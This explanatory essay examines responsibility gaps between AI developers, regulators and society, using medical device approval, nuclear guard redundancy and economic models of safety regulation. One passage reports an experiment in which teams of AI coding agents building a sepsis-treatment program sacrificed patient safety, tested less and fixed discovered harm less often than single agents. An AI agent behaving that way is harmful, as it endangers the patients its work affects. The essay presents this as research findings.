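# Who catches the danger? AI developers, regulators and society relying on one another for safety

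## What a responsibility gap is and how approval systems divide the work

Companies that build advanced AI test their models and set limits on them, and they count on governments, independent testers and the institutions that use the models to catch what they miss. Regulators, in turn, depend on the companies for much of what they know. Medicine has worked this way for decades. In the United States, a manufacturer tests a new drug or implant, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results, and doctors and hospitals report injuries that turn up later. Several checkers can catch a danger that any one of them would have overlooked, but they can also let it through if each believes that another has looked.

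A transplant at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina went wrong in this way in February 2003. Carolina Donor Services, which procured organs for the hospital, phoned to offer a heart for a patient whose blood type matched. James Jaggers, the surgeon in charge of paediatric heart transplants, declined it for that patient and asked whether the heart and lungs could go to another, 17-year-old Jesica Santillan. The donor service promised to check and call back. According to *Error occurred when confirming blood type* (2003), an account written for hospital risk managers, Jaggers thought the service would look up her blood type in its database. The service assumed he already knew the donor's type because it had told him on the phone. When it called back to say that the lungs were available too, he took this to mean that the organs matched in every way.

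According to Duke Health's *Chronology of Events Regarding Jesica Santillan*, the hospital's immunology laboratory called the operating room about the blood-type mismatch at around 10 p.m. on February 7, when the new organs were already in place. Santillan died on February 22, two days after a second transplant.

### Duty, information and power

In a case like this, it helps to ask who had a duty to deal with the danger under a law, contract or settled procedure, who had the information or could have got it in time, and who had the power to stop the harm. A responsibility gap is a danger for which no single party has all three, though each may assume that another does.

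At Duke the laboratory had the information only once it was too late to use it. The surgeon who travelled to collect the organs had the donor's paperwork and could have refused them, but spotting the mismatch also required knowing the recipient's blood type. Jaggers had the power to refuse and could have learned both blood types by asking. It is less clear whether he also had a duty to check that they matched. A year later the Duke Chronicle's *Year later, meaning of Santillán case still debated* (2004) quoted the donor service as saying that Duke's surgeons had confirmed it was their responsibility to know their patients' blood types. If so, there was no gap, and one person with everything he needed made a mistake. The hospital's chief executive, Fulkerson (2003), in *Duke Releases Letter to UNOS Concerning Jesica Santillan*, put more weight on the process, which had "no structured redundancy"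 at several points where people erred. On that reading, nobody clearly had the job of confirming the match. The first reading calls for correcting whoever neglected the job, and the second for having someone take it on.

To fix this, Duke now requires the transplant surgeon, the transplant coordinator and the procuring surgeon each to verify the match, and gives the procuring surgeon the recipient's blood type in advance. But extra checkers help only if they really check. A 2026 review of hospital nursing, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and those checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

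Philosophers use the phrase "responsibility gap" differently. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody has enough control over some actions of learning machines to be justly blamed for them. Usually, the operator is responsible for the consequences when a machine behaves as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Both rules depend on the responsible party having control, and that control weakens when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, an office lift adjusts its own program to the building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so a costly meeting goes ahead without him. The manufacturer could not have predicted that the lift would do this.

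That question is about fairness after harm, while the three tests are about preventing it, and either can fail without the other. A fully predictable machine that doesn't learn can still hurt people because its maker and its inspector each left a test to the other, even if a court later finds someone to pay. Conversely, a learning lift leaves no gap in the sense used here if an inspector has the duty to test it, the records needed to do so and the power to shut it down.

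The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a more closely related problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He called it the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson rejected the common excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it clears one official it also clears the next, until no one is responsible. He also comes close to the tests of information and power in that work, observing that people who knew of a defect in an organisation may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known about it.

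Thompson proposes appointing named overseers who answer for the design of the organisation and who are independent and knowledgeable. These qualities are hard to combine because the best knowledge of an organisation comes from inside it: "Knowing more may require depending more." Drug and AI regulators have the same difficulty. The main difference is that Thompson mostly has in mind people who all contributed to the harm, whereas a responsibility gap can also open between organisations that did nothing, each waiting for the other.

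### Who relies on whom, and two reasons to take less care

Developers may rely on regulators to catch a dangerous product. Regulators rely on developers for evidence and tests, and often for the definition of the risk itself. When both kinds of reliance involve the same danger, the reliance is mutual. Developers and regulators also rely on society, meaning the users, hospitals, insurers, courts and other institutions that must notice, absorb and repair harm. Society's capacity to do this is called societal resilience.

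The division of work between regulators and insurers can blur. Dhruva, Darrow and colleagues, in *Ensuring Patient Safety and Benefit in Use of Medical Devices*, describe an FDA programme for "breakthrough" devices under which the agency may accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks at the time of approval. Insurers could provide a second check by refusing to pay until better evidence arrives. But since late 2019 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, has paid extra for devices with the FDA's breakthrough label and has waived its own 19-year-old requirement of "substantial clinical improvement" for them. The FDA's label therefore led Medicare to relax its own check on devices whose benefits and risks may be less certain than usual.

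An outside check is any test, review, inspection or approval of a product by someone other than its maker. A firm that faces one might cut its internal safety effort (what it spends or gives up for safety beyond what others force on it) for either of two reasons. Under the reliance effect, the firm takes less care because it believes the checker will catch the problem. On Duke's account, this happened to Jaggers, and it did not depend on whether anyone could sue him. Under the legal-protection effect, the firm takes less care because approval shields it from paying for harm. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, recounts that the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that full FDA approval of a device blocks many claims under state law. Lawyers call this doctrine preemption.

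When a legal shield protects a firm, its managers may know that the FDA overlooked a weak part and still decline to pay for a stronger one, because approval would defeat the lawsuits. A firm without a shield may skip a test because it trusts the reviewers to spot trouble. Telling firms how little the reviewers look at would reduce that misplaced trust, but it would not remove the shield.

For the same reason, evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other. An advisory review with no legal weight can produce the reliance effect but not the legal-protection effect. A ruling that changes how much approval protects a maker in a lawsuit, while the FDA goes on reviewing as before, tests the legal-protection effect. Many real reforms change both review and legal protection at once. When the FDA exempts a type of device from review, as in some of the cases Rogers studied, the maker can lose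 both, and a later rise in care does not by itself show which one had been reducing care.

### How American drug and device approval works

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval (Dabrowska and Thaul, 2018, *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*). The examination before sale is called premarket review. The company, or "sponsor", must show that the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use. The FDA oversees the clinical trials for safety but does not conduct them. Its physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review the data that the sponsor submits.

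Policy partly determines how much a sponsor must submit. The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reported that the agency's leaders made one rigorous study their "default position" in February 2026, replacing the longstanding rule of two. The change is smaller than it sounds because, as BioPharma Dive noted, many drugs had already reached the market on a single pivotal study under changes Congress made in 1997.

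Devices follow a separate law, the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sorts them by risk. Sarata (2023), in *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, gives an example of each class:

| Class | Risk | Example | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Elastic bandage | Registration, labelling and other general rules; mostly exempt from premarket review |
| II | Moderate | Stethoscope | Clearance by similarity, known as 510(k), plus rules specific to the device type |
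| III | High | Silicone gel-filled breast implant | Full premarket approval |

In premarket approval, the FDA directly assesses whether a device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use. The maker submits clinical data, inspectors examine the factory, and a panel of outside experts generally reviews any first-of-its-kind device. In a 510(k) review, the agency instead assesses whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

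A predicate may itself have come to market because it was similar to an earlier device, in a chain that goes back to products on sale before May 28, 1976. As Dhruva and colleagues point out, Congress recognised early on that nobody had required those original predicates to be safe or effective, so equivalence to them did not fully assure safety. Even so, this route accounted for 3,173 devices in 2017, or 82% of all those the FDA cleared or approved. For 2025, the consultancy Emergo by UL counted 3,238 clearances and 41 original premarket approvals in the agency's databases. It also found 2,210 supplements, which cover changes to devices that already have approval.

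Cost helps to explain the imbalance. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage device firms that put the average cost of the 510(k) route at $24 million and of premarket approval at $75 million. A middle route, called De Novo, exists for new kinds of device with no predicate. The law automatically places such a device in class III, but if its risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask the FDA to move it to class I or II, where it can serve as a predicate for later products.

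A manufacturer still has duties after its product goes on sale. Drug manufacturers must report serious and unexpected adverse events within 15 days of learning of them, according to *Finding Medical Device and Drug Approval Information Through the FDA Databases* (Costin, 2024). Device makers have 30 days to report that a product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and five working days if the public needs protection quickly. Hospitals must also report deaths. The FDA can order a firm to carry out further studies. The agency's device centre oversees 264,670 regulated devices and 25,530 manufacturing firms, according to its *CDRH Annual Report 2025* (FDA, 2025).

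The National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) describes a design in which review before sale and control after it work together. Either can safely be incomplete only if the other does its part. Control after sale failed with Essure, a permanent birth-control implant. Dhruva and colleagues recount that the FDA approved it in 2002 on data from 926 women, with at most two years of follow-up. About 750,000 women then received it. The studies that should have followed approval were stopped early or never completed, while thousands of women reported bleeding, pain and unintended pregnancies. The FDA eventually demanded new studies, and the manufacturer withdrew the implant in 2018. For those sixteen years the agency had the duty to oversee the device and the power to act against it, but it lacked good long-term information, which it had left to studies after sale.

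### The same jobs in frontier AI

In frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta play the manufacturer's role. They build the models, run most of the tests and decide when to release. Many also publish a safety framework that explains how the company will identify and limit severe risks. Outside assessors such as METR and Apollo Research test models or review the developers' safety claims, usually on terms agreed with the developers. The British government also tests models through its AI Security Institute. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models, and California and some other US states have laws on frontier developers. No US regulator has quite the FDA's role, because developers don't need a federal agency's approval to sell a frontier model. Businesses that deploy the models,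 security researchers and ordinary users play the hospital's role of noticing and reporting harm, though most of them have no duty to report anything.

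## The view that outside checks make developers less careful

An outside check can make a product less safe if the product's makers become less careful and this reduces safety by more than the check adds. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) made this argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts testifying to the US Congress urged those sites to hire more guards. Sagan warned that doing so could increase the risk of nuclear terrorism. The design researcher Don Norman agreed in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), adding that many attempts to make systems safer or more secure have the opposite effect.

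Sagan gives three reasons, which he calls common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. In a common-mode error, a single cause defeats several protections at once. The DC-10 airliner, for example, had three hydraulic systems so pilots could still steer if one failed. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the debris cut all three.

The shared cause can also be a person or a working condition. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Matthew Bunn (2004) accepts that each extra guard is one more person who might be helping the attackers. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* gives the example of a busy clinic where a physicist does a second check of treatment plans. If every physicist there is short of time, the second check can miss the same item as the first.

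Social shirking means that people put in less effort when others share the task, and overcompensation means that they take bigger risks when they feel better protected. A site manager who trusts a larger guard force might keep more dangerous material in one place, and an AI developer that trusts outside assessors might release a more capable model than it otherwise would. A backup can also hide failures because, according to the review of accident models, people rarely notice that the first barrier failed when a second one prevents an accident. The first can then keep getting worse until neither barrier prevents an accident.

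A shared cause can make a second check fail along with the first, even when everyone works as hard as before. Shirking and overcompensation, by contrast, are both forms of the reliance effect.

### How much relaxation it takes

Suppose a developer's own tests catch 95% of the serious flaws in its models and miss 5%. If an outside assessor also catches 95%, and its misses are unrelated to the developer's, only 5% of that 5%, or 0.25%, gets through. Now suppose each relies on the other and becomes less careful, so that each catches only 75%. Together they miss 25% of 25%, or 6.25%, which is more than the careful developer missed alone. If the assessor only reads the developer's report, the full 25% that the developer now misses gets through.

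These percentages are invented, but the same arithmetic shows how much less careful each side can become before the public is worse off. Two equally good checkers together catch more flaws than the single diligent one as long as each catches more than about 78%. If the outside assessor catches only half of the flaws, the combined result is worse than before once the developer's own rate drops below 90%. If the assessor actually catches 95%, the developer could stop testing altogether and the public would be no worse off.

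Shared blind spots matter just as much. Suppose neither the developer's tests nor the assessor's can reveal 2% of all flaws, perhaps because both use the same test suite. Suppose also that each catches 95% of flaws overall. Together they miss about 2.1%, roughly eight times the 0.25% that two independent checks would miss, even though neither has become less careful.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a similar calculation, which Bunn describes. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each guard who joins takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. Bunn then tried gentler assumptions, in which each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or by 0.95. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, the chance that the whole force succeeds works out as follows:

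| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard (Sagan) | Each multiplied by 0.85 | Each multiplied by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even on Sagan's assumption, the second guard helps. The harm comes from adding more and more guards, and a developer facing its first serious outside check is in a quite different situation. Bunn also points out that nobody had published data on how strongly guards affect one another, so nobody could say which column was closest to the truth. Sagan largely agreed. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), the transcript of a Stanford talk, he called the exchange with Bunn "more theoretical" and said it had shown them both how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

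Bunn also gives reasons why a larger guard force might be more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and having more guards might persuade them to stay and fight. A larger force could also post two guards at every critical point, so that a traitor could not act alone. But he cites interviews suggesting that the rush to add guards after 2001 left some plants with overtired staff, hastier background checks and pressure on pay, which would weaken a guard force even if nobody in it was shirking.

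### Whether people and AI agents relax in groups

Experiments find that people check less when they share the job. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes the few that exist. In two aviation studies, pairs of people noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. Other researchers found that people working in pairs verified fewer of the decisions of an automated system in a chemical plant than people working alone did. In one of these studies, the number of decisions that at least one member of a pair checked did not differ significantly from the number that a single person checked, so the second person added almost nothing. Westbrook and colleagues observed much the same with the second nurse in hospital double-checks.

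Psychologists call the wider pattern diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in 1968 with experiments on bystanders. Students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Those who believed that nobody else could hear it sought help more often and sooner than those who believed that others were listening.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. They asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project manager split the work into eight parts, one for each coder. All nine agents ran on the same Anthropic model. The researchers tested five models, typically running each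 set-up about 30 times per model.

No program could meet both goals in the instructions, which were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. The 100 test records included 28 patients with sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up for savings.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two less capable models. The order changed on another task, in which a news recommender had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3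 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

To find out why, the researchers had a model read the transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams running on Mythos Preview tried the finished program on real data less often than single agents did. They also discovered harm to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. For the recommender, they consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

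Extra review did not reliably help, whether it came from dedicated reviewers, fellow coders or the project manager, and even when the researchers told reviewers to look specifically for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead had to make sure the finished program met the safety goal and could change any file to do so. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the project manager brought the gain to 32 points. This combination was the most reliable across models, and it left no responsibility gap because one agent had the duty, information and power to make the program safe.

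The studies of bystanders and agents are not evidence about companies, however. Darley and Latané's students had minutes to react to an emergency among strangers, and no contract required them to help. The agents were copies of one model working towards the same goals. Srinivasan and colleagues note that models learn to follow specifications closely, so staying within an assigned task can be sensible behaviour for each agent. A company saves money when it cuts a test, whereas no student or agent earned more by doing less. But a company also employs people whose job is safety, and it can ask a regulator what the regulator will examine. Its employees may well make the kind of mistake that happened at Duke, but whether its managers would choose to spend less on safety depends on their incentives.

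### How a weak safety rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study those incentives with a mathematical model of two firms. An upstream developer makes a general-purpose AI model, and a downstream firm adapts it for a particular use, such as health care or law. Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, called a floor, for one firm, both or neither.
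2. The developer chooses how much to invest in the model's performance and safety, or drops out.
3. The downstream firm sees the result and decides how much to add, or drops out.
4. The product earns revenue, which rises with its performance and safety, and the firms split the revenue in agreed shares.

If either firm drops out, both earn nothing. Otherwise each earns its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own investment. Costs rise with the square of effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. The downstream firm pays only for what it adds to the developer's work.

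A simpler version with safety alone is enough to show how a rule can backfire. Let *x* be the safety that the developer supplies and *S* the safety of the final product. Suppose that each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 2, that the firms split it equally, and that both have a cost coefficient of 1. Each firm then receives *S*, and their profits are:

- developer: *S* − *x*²
- downstream firm: *S* − (*S* − *x*)²

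The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has estimated them from real companies.

Solving such a game starts with whoever moves last. With no rule, the downstream firm gains 1 for each unit of safety it adds, while the cost of adding a little more rises with the amount it has already added. The two are equal at 0.5 units, so the firm stops there, whatever the developer did. The developer can predict this, so it knows that each unit it supplies will raise final safety by one unit. By the same calculation, it also supplies 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each firm makes 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

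Now the regulator requires the downstream firm to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.9. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule changes what happens if the developer does nothing. Instead of stopping at 0.5, the downstream firm must now reach 0.9 or leave the market. Reaching 0.9 costs it 0.9² = 0.81 and brings in 0.9, so it stays and makes a profit of 0.09. The developer therefore makes 0.9 by supplying no safety, compared with 0.75 by supplying 0.5 as before. It cuts its effort to zero, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

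The developer would not benefit from supplying a little safety either. Any amount up to 0.4 would only save the downstream firm work, because the product's safety would still be exactly 0.9.

With a floor of 1.2, however, meeting it alone would cost the downstream firm 1.44, more than the 1.2 it would receive, so it would leave and the developer would earn nothing. The developer therefore supplies about 0.105 of the safety itself, just enough for the downstream firm to break even. Final safety rises to 1.2, but the developer takes all the profit.

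The regulator can also keep the downstream floor at 0.9 and require the developer to supply at least 0.5. The developer then can't cut its contribution below 0.5, the downstream firm adds its usual 0.5, and final safety returns to 1.0. Raising the floors to 0.6 for the developer and 1.2 for the final product improves safety, and both firms earn more than they did without a rule.

| Rule | Developer supplies | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
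|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Downstream floor of 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Downstream floor of 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Downstream floor of 1.2 | 0.105 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Developer floor of 0.5, downstream floor of 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Developer floor of 0.6, downstream floor of 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this example, downstream floors between 0.75 and 1.0 reduce safety. The loss is largest just above 0.75, at almost a quarter. A floor below 0.75 has no effect, because the developer would earn less by relying on it than it already earns.

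The firms do not reach the last row by themselves because each pays the full cost of its own extra effort but gets only half of the revenue from it. Suppose they agree to contribute 0.6 each. Once the developer has contributed its 0.6, the downstream firm can make 0.85 by adding only 0.5, slightly more than the 0.84 it would make by keeping its word. The developer expects this, so it doesn't contribute 0.6. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation of both firms as a "commitment device", because each can invest knowing that the other must too. On this account, a developer could have a commercial reason to ask for regulation, as long as the rules also bind the firms it works with.

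Both results hold well beyond one set of numbers. In the full model, which includes performance as well as safety, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak downstream floor backfires whenever costs have the squared form and the firms would invest in both qualities without regulation. A floor is weak if it is at or below the level of safety the firms would reach anyway. They also prove that regulating both firms helps, but under a somewhat stricter condition, which rules out cases where work on safety makes performance much cheaper. Since a downstream firm left with almost nothing might demand a larger share of the revenue, they also let the firms bargain over how to split it. In 49,686 simulated games, some weak rules still backfired under each of the three bargaining methods they tried.

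In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026), Laufer compares the situation to food safety. If restaurants had to inspect every ingredient and their suppliers had no duties, suppliers could relax their own quality control, knowing that an inspection would follow. They would be right about the inspection, unlike the surgeon in the Duke transplant, who was wrong about what the donor service would check. Nobody in the model makes a mistake either. The developer correctly predicts that the downstream firm will meet the standard, so it stops paying for anything better. Training people to communicate more clearly would not change this. The model also has no courts, so legal protection can't explain the developer's behaviour, which comes from the reliance effect alone.

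### Where the model stops applying

The downstream firm in the model repairs whatever the developer leaves undone, whereas an inspector usually leaves the repairs to the developer. If the FDA finds a device unsafe, for example, it refuses approval and the manufacturer has to do the extra work. Such a review is closer to a minimum safety standard for the developer, and Laufer and colleagues find that setting a minimum for the developer alone never backfires. Their result is therefore a stronger argument against leaving safety to the businesses that deploy AI models than against having a regulator review the models themselves. A developer could still take less care before a review if it expected the reviewers to find its flaws for it, but the model does not cover that case, because everyone in it knows exactly how safe the product is.

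The model also assumes that customers will pay for safety. A hospital may pay more for software that summarises patients' notes correctly, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the underlying AI model to build a weapon. Real developers may spend money on preventing such misuse out of conviction or fear of lawsuits, but the model leaves out both motives. If customers paid nothing for safety, the firms in the model would supply none without regulation, so a weak regulatory floor could not make them less careful. The argument is therefore strongest for harms that customers notice and would pay to avoid, and weaker for severe harms to outsiders.

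Real developers also have many customers and competitors. Competition, which Laufer and colleagues leave for later work, could weaken the effect. A downstream firm that makes only 0.09 would have good reason to switch to a rival developer that supplies more safety. But having several downstream firms does not by itself remove the problem. Suppose the developer in the example sells to two identical firms. With no rule, it supplies 1.0 because its effort now earns revenue from two products, and both products reach 1.5. If the regulator sets a floor of 1.4 for only one firm, the developer does better by cutting its contribution to 0.5. The regulated product then ends at 1.4 and the unregulated one at 1.0, so the customers not covered by the rule lose the most.

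Finally, the floor in the model always holds, because a firm that cannot meet it leaves the market, but real regulators miss violations. Suppose the developer trusts the floor of 0.9 and supplies nothing, but the downstream firm finds that nobody is checking. The downstream firm then adds only the 0.5 it would have chosen anyway, so final safety is 0.5, half of what the two firms would have supplied with no rule. The developer's profit also falls, from 0.75 to 0.5. It would have reason to start investing again, but only once it discovered that the rule was not working.

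## The view that outside checks make developers more careful

Even without outside checks, a firm has some reason to take care, because the people it harms can sue. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, asked when that threat is enough and when a regulator should also set rules in advance. The answer depends on who knows more about the danger, what each system costs to run, whether the firm could pay for the harm, and whether its victims would sue.

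Suppose a firm owns $10 million and sells a product with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so a $1 million safeguard that removes the danger is worth buying. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss from lawsuits is only $100,000, and it does better without the safeguard. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies such firms, which are "judgment-proof" because they cannot fully pay what a court says they owe. A much richer firm might also skip the safeguard if the harm is hard to trace. If victims sue over only a twentieth of the harm, the firm expects to pay $500,000, which is still less than the safeguard costs.

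A rule that requires a safeguard before sale works even if the firm is too poor to pay damages and its victims never learn whom to blame. Shavell (1983), in a draft of the 1984 article, concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* adds another situation that favors combining rules with lawsuits, which is when money cannot fully compensate the victims, as when they die. Frontier AI could meet several of these conditions at once. Even a very rich developer would be unable to pay the full damages from a large enough catastrophe.

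### How a modest rule can raise care

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a reason to combine rules and lawsuits that applies even when a firm can pay and its victims always sue. Under negligence law, a firm pays for an accident only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have taken. But the firm has to choose its level of care before it knows how much the court will require.

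This uncertainty has two opposite effects. Extra care makes the firm more likely to meet the court's standard, and this gives it a strong incentive to be careful when it knows roughly what the standard will be. But a lenient court might not make the firm pay for an accident, which weakens its incentive to prevent one. When the standard is very uncertain, the firm tends to take too little care. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example.

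In the model, care of *x* costs the firm *C*(*x*) and leaves an expected harm of *A*(*x*). The best level for society minimises *C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*). The firm instead minimises *C*(*x*) + *R*(*x*)*A*(*x*), where *R*(*x*) is the chance that the court will demand more care than *x*. To see what a rule does, suppose that each unit of care costs 1 and that the expected harm is (20 − *x*)²/20. These figures are invented. Society does best with 10 units of care, and the firm chooses as follows:

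| Standard the firm expects from the court | Regulator's minimum | Care the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 20, all equally likely | None | 8.5 |
| Anything from 8 to 12, all equally likely | None | 11.5 |
| Anything from 5 to 20, all equally likely | 5 | 10 |
| Anything from 10 to 20, all equally likely | 10 | 11.8 |
| None, because meeting the minimum defeats any lawsuit | 5 | 5 |

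With no rule and a very uncertain standard, the firm takes 8.5 units of care. A minimum of 5 leads it to take 10, even though it already exceeds the minimum, because it now expects that no court will accept less than 5 and so has more to gain from extra care. A minimum of 10 would lead it to take more care than society wants. Kolstad and colleagues therefore conclude that a regulator who can count on lawsuits should set the minimum below the level of care that society wants. If firms are already too careful, as in the second row, a rule makes matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the published article, treated the case for adding a rule as a conjecture and completed the argument with one mild extra assumption.

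The last row of the table shows what happens under a full compliance defence, a rule that lets a firm defeat a lawsuit by showing that it met the regulator's requirements. The firm takes only the minimum care required, which is less than it took with no regulation. Kolstad and colleagues assumed that this legal-protection effect did not occur, writing in 1987 that no court accepted compliance as a complete defence to negligence. The Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel* brought the law on fully approved medical devices closer to a full compliance defence.

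### Testing before anyone inspects

A regulator that can refuse a product may change what a firm does long before any review. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a firm and a regulator that are both unsure how good a new product is, though the firm has the better estimate. The firm can run up to two tests, which cost money and have public pass or fail results, and then apply for approval or give up. The regulator wants higher quality than the firm needs to make a profit.

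In an example that fits the model, a product is either promising, with an expected quality of 40 out of 100, or weak, with 30. Only the firm knows which it is. The regulator requires an expected quality of 41, so it would refuse either product untested. Passing one test raises the promising product to about 45 and the weak one to about 36. The weak product needs to pass two tests, which bring it to just under 42. If there were no regulator, the firm would sell either product untested, because both are profitable and tests cost money. The regulator's requirement leads the firm to test even the promising product, and the firm may abandon the weak one after a single failed test.

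Much of the sorting of new drugs happens before the FDA's review. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records for 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials in roughly the previous 30 years. Companies had submitted only 2,789 of them for approval, about one in six. Fear of refusal can't explain every unsubmitted drug, since some were still in development and companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons.

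In the model, a firm's size also affects how likely the regulator is to approve its bad products. Large firms can usually test more cheaply than small ones, so they save less by stopping early. If a small firm applies after little testing, the regulator may suspect that it is avoiding the cost of another test, and refuse. The regulator trusts a large firm's early application more, and so approves more bad products from large firms. After long testing the pattern reverses. A small firm that kept paying for expensive tests must have had faith in its product, so the regulator trusts it more and sometimes approves a bad product.

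Carpenter and Ting looked for this pattern in two sets of FDA approvals. For 196 drugs, they measured how much text a government audit devoted to significant safety changes made to the label after approval. For another 1,071, they recorded whether the drug later left the market in at least one other highly developed country, and 6.1% had. They judged a firm's size and experience by how many drugs it had already taken into human trials.

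Among larger firms' drugs with long development times, more experience was associated with fewer apparent mistakes in both datasets. In the international data, a one-standard-deviation increase in experience was associated with a 9-percentage-point fall in withdrawals. The opposite pattern for short development times was statistically clear in only one group, which had 18 drugs. Among smaller firms, experience made no clear difference, as the model predicts.

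These results support the model's account of how the FDA interprets an application. They are weaker evidence on whether approval makes firms careful, because every drug in the data had to pass the FDA and the measures count the agency's mistakes, not the firms' precautions. The model also gives firms no way to make a product safer. A firm can only learn from testing that its product is bad and withdraw it.

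### What buyers and inspectors add

Approval may also reward firms that meet a high standard. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) extends the model to the people who use the product. Firms test more than they would on their own, so buyers are less uncertain about the products. This makes buyers more willing to try approved products and quicker to switch to better ones, even if approval has barely improved quality. A hospital that would not buy an unknown AI diagnostic tool might buy one that had passed a demanding review, so the developer would earn more by passing.

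The argument is purely theoretical. Carpenter and colleagues leave out many of the costs of approval and say their model does not by itself justify creating an agency like the FDA. Confidence can also make buyers less careful, as when Medicare relaxed its own check on devices that had the FDA's breakthrough label.

Research on air pollution regulation offers evidence on whether scrutiny changes firms' behaviour. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation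 can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

So closer watching went along with more voluntary effort, as supporters of outside checks would expect. But the study is observational, and regulators may watch some facilities more closely for reasons that also affect whether those facilities keep their promises. The finding about threats also counts against the view that more pressure always produces more care. A developer that publishes a safety framework to head off a law may be less committed to the framework than one that publishes it unprompted.

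Regulators also respond to such promises. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then scrutinised them less. Both changes were clear only at facilities with clean records, so regulators seem to have eased scrutiny at the right facilities. But if scrutiny helps get facilities to keep their promises, easing it could eventually weaken the behaviour that earned the regulators' trust.

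### Aiming at the test

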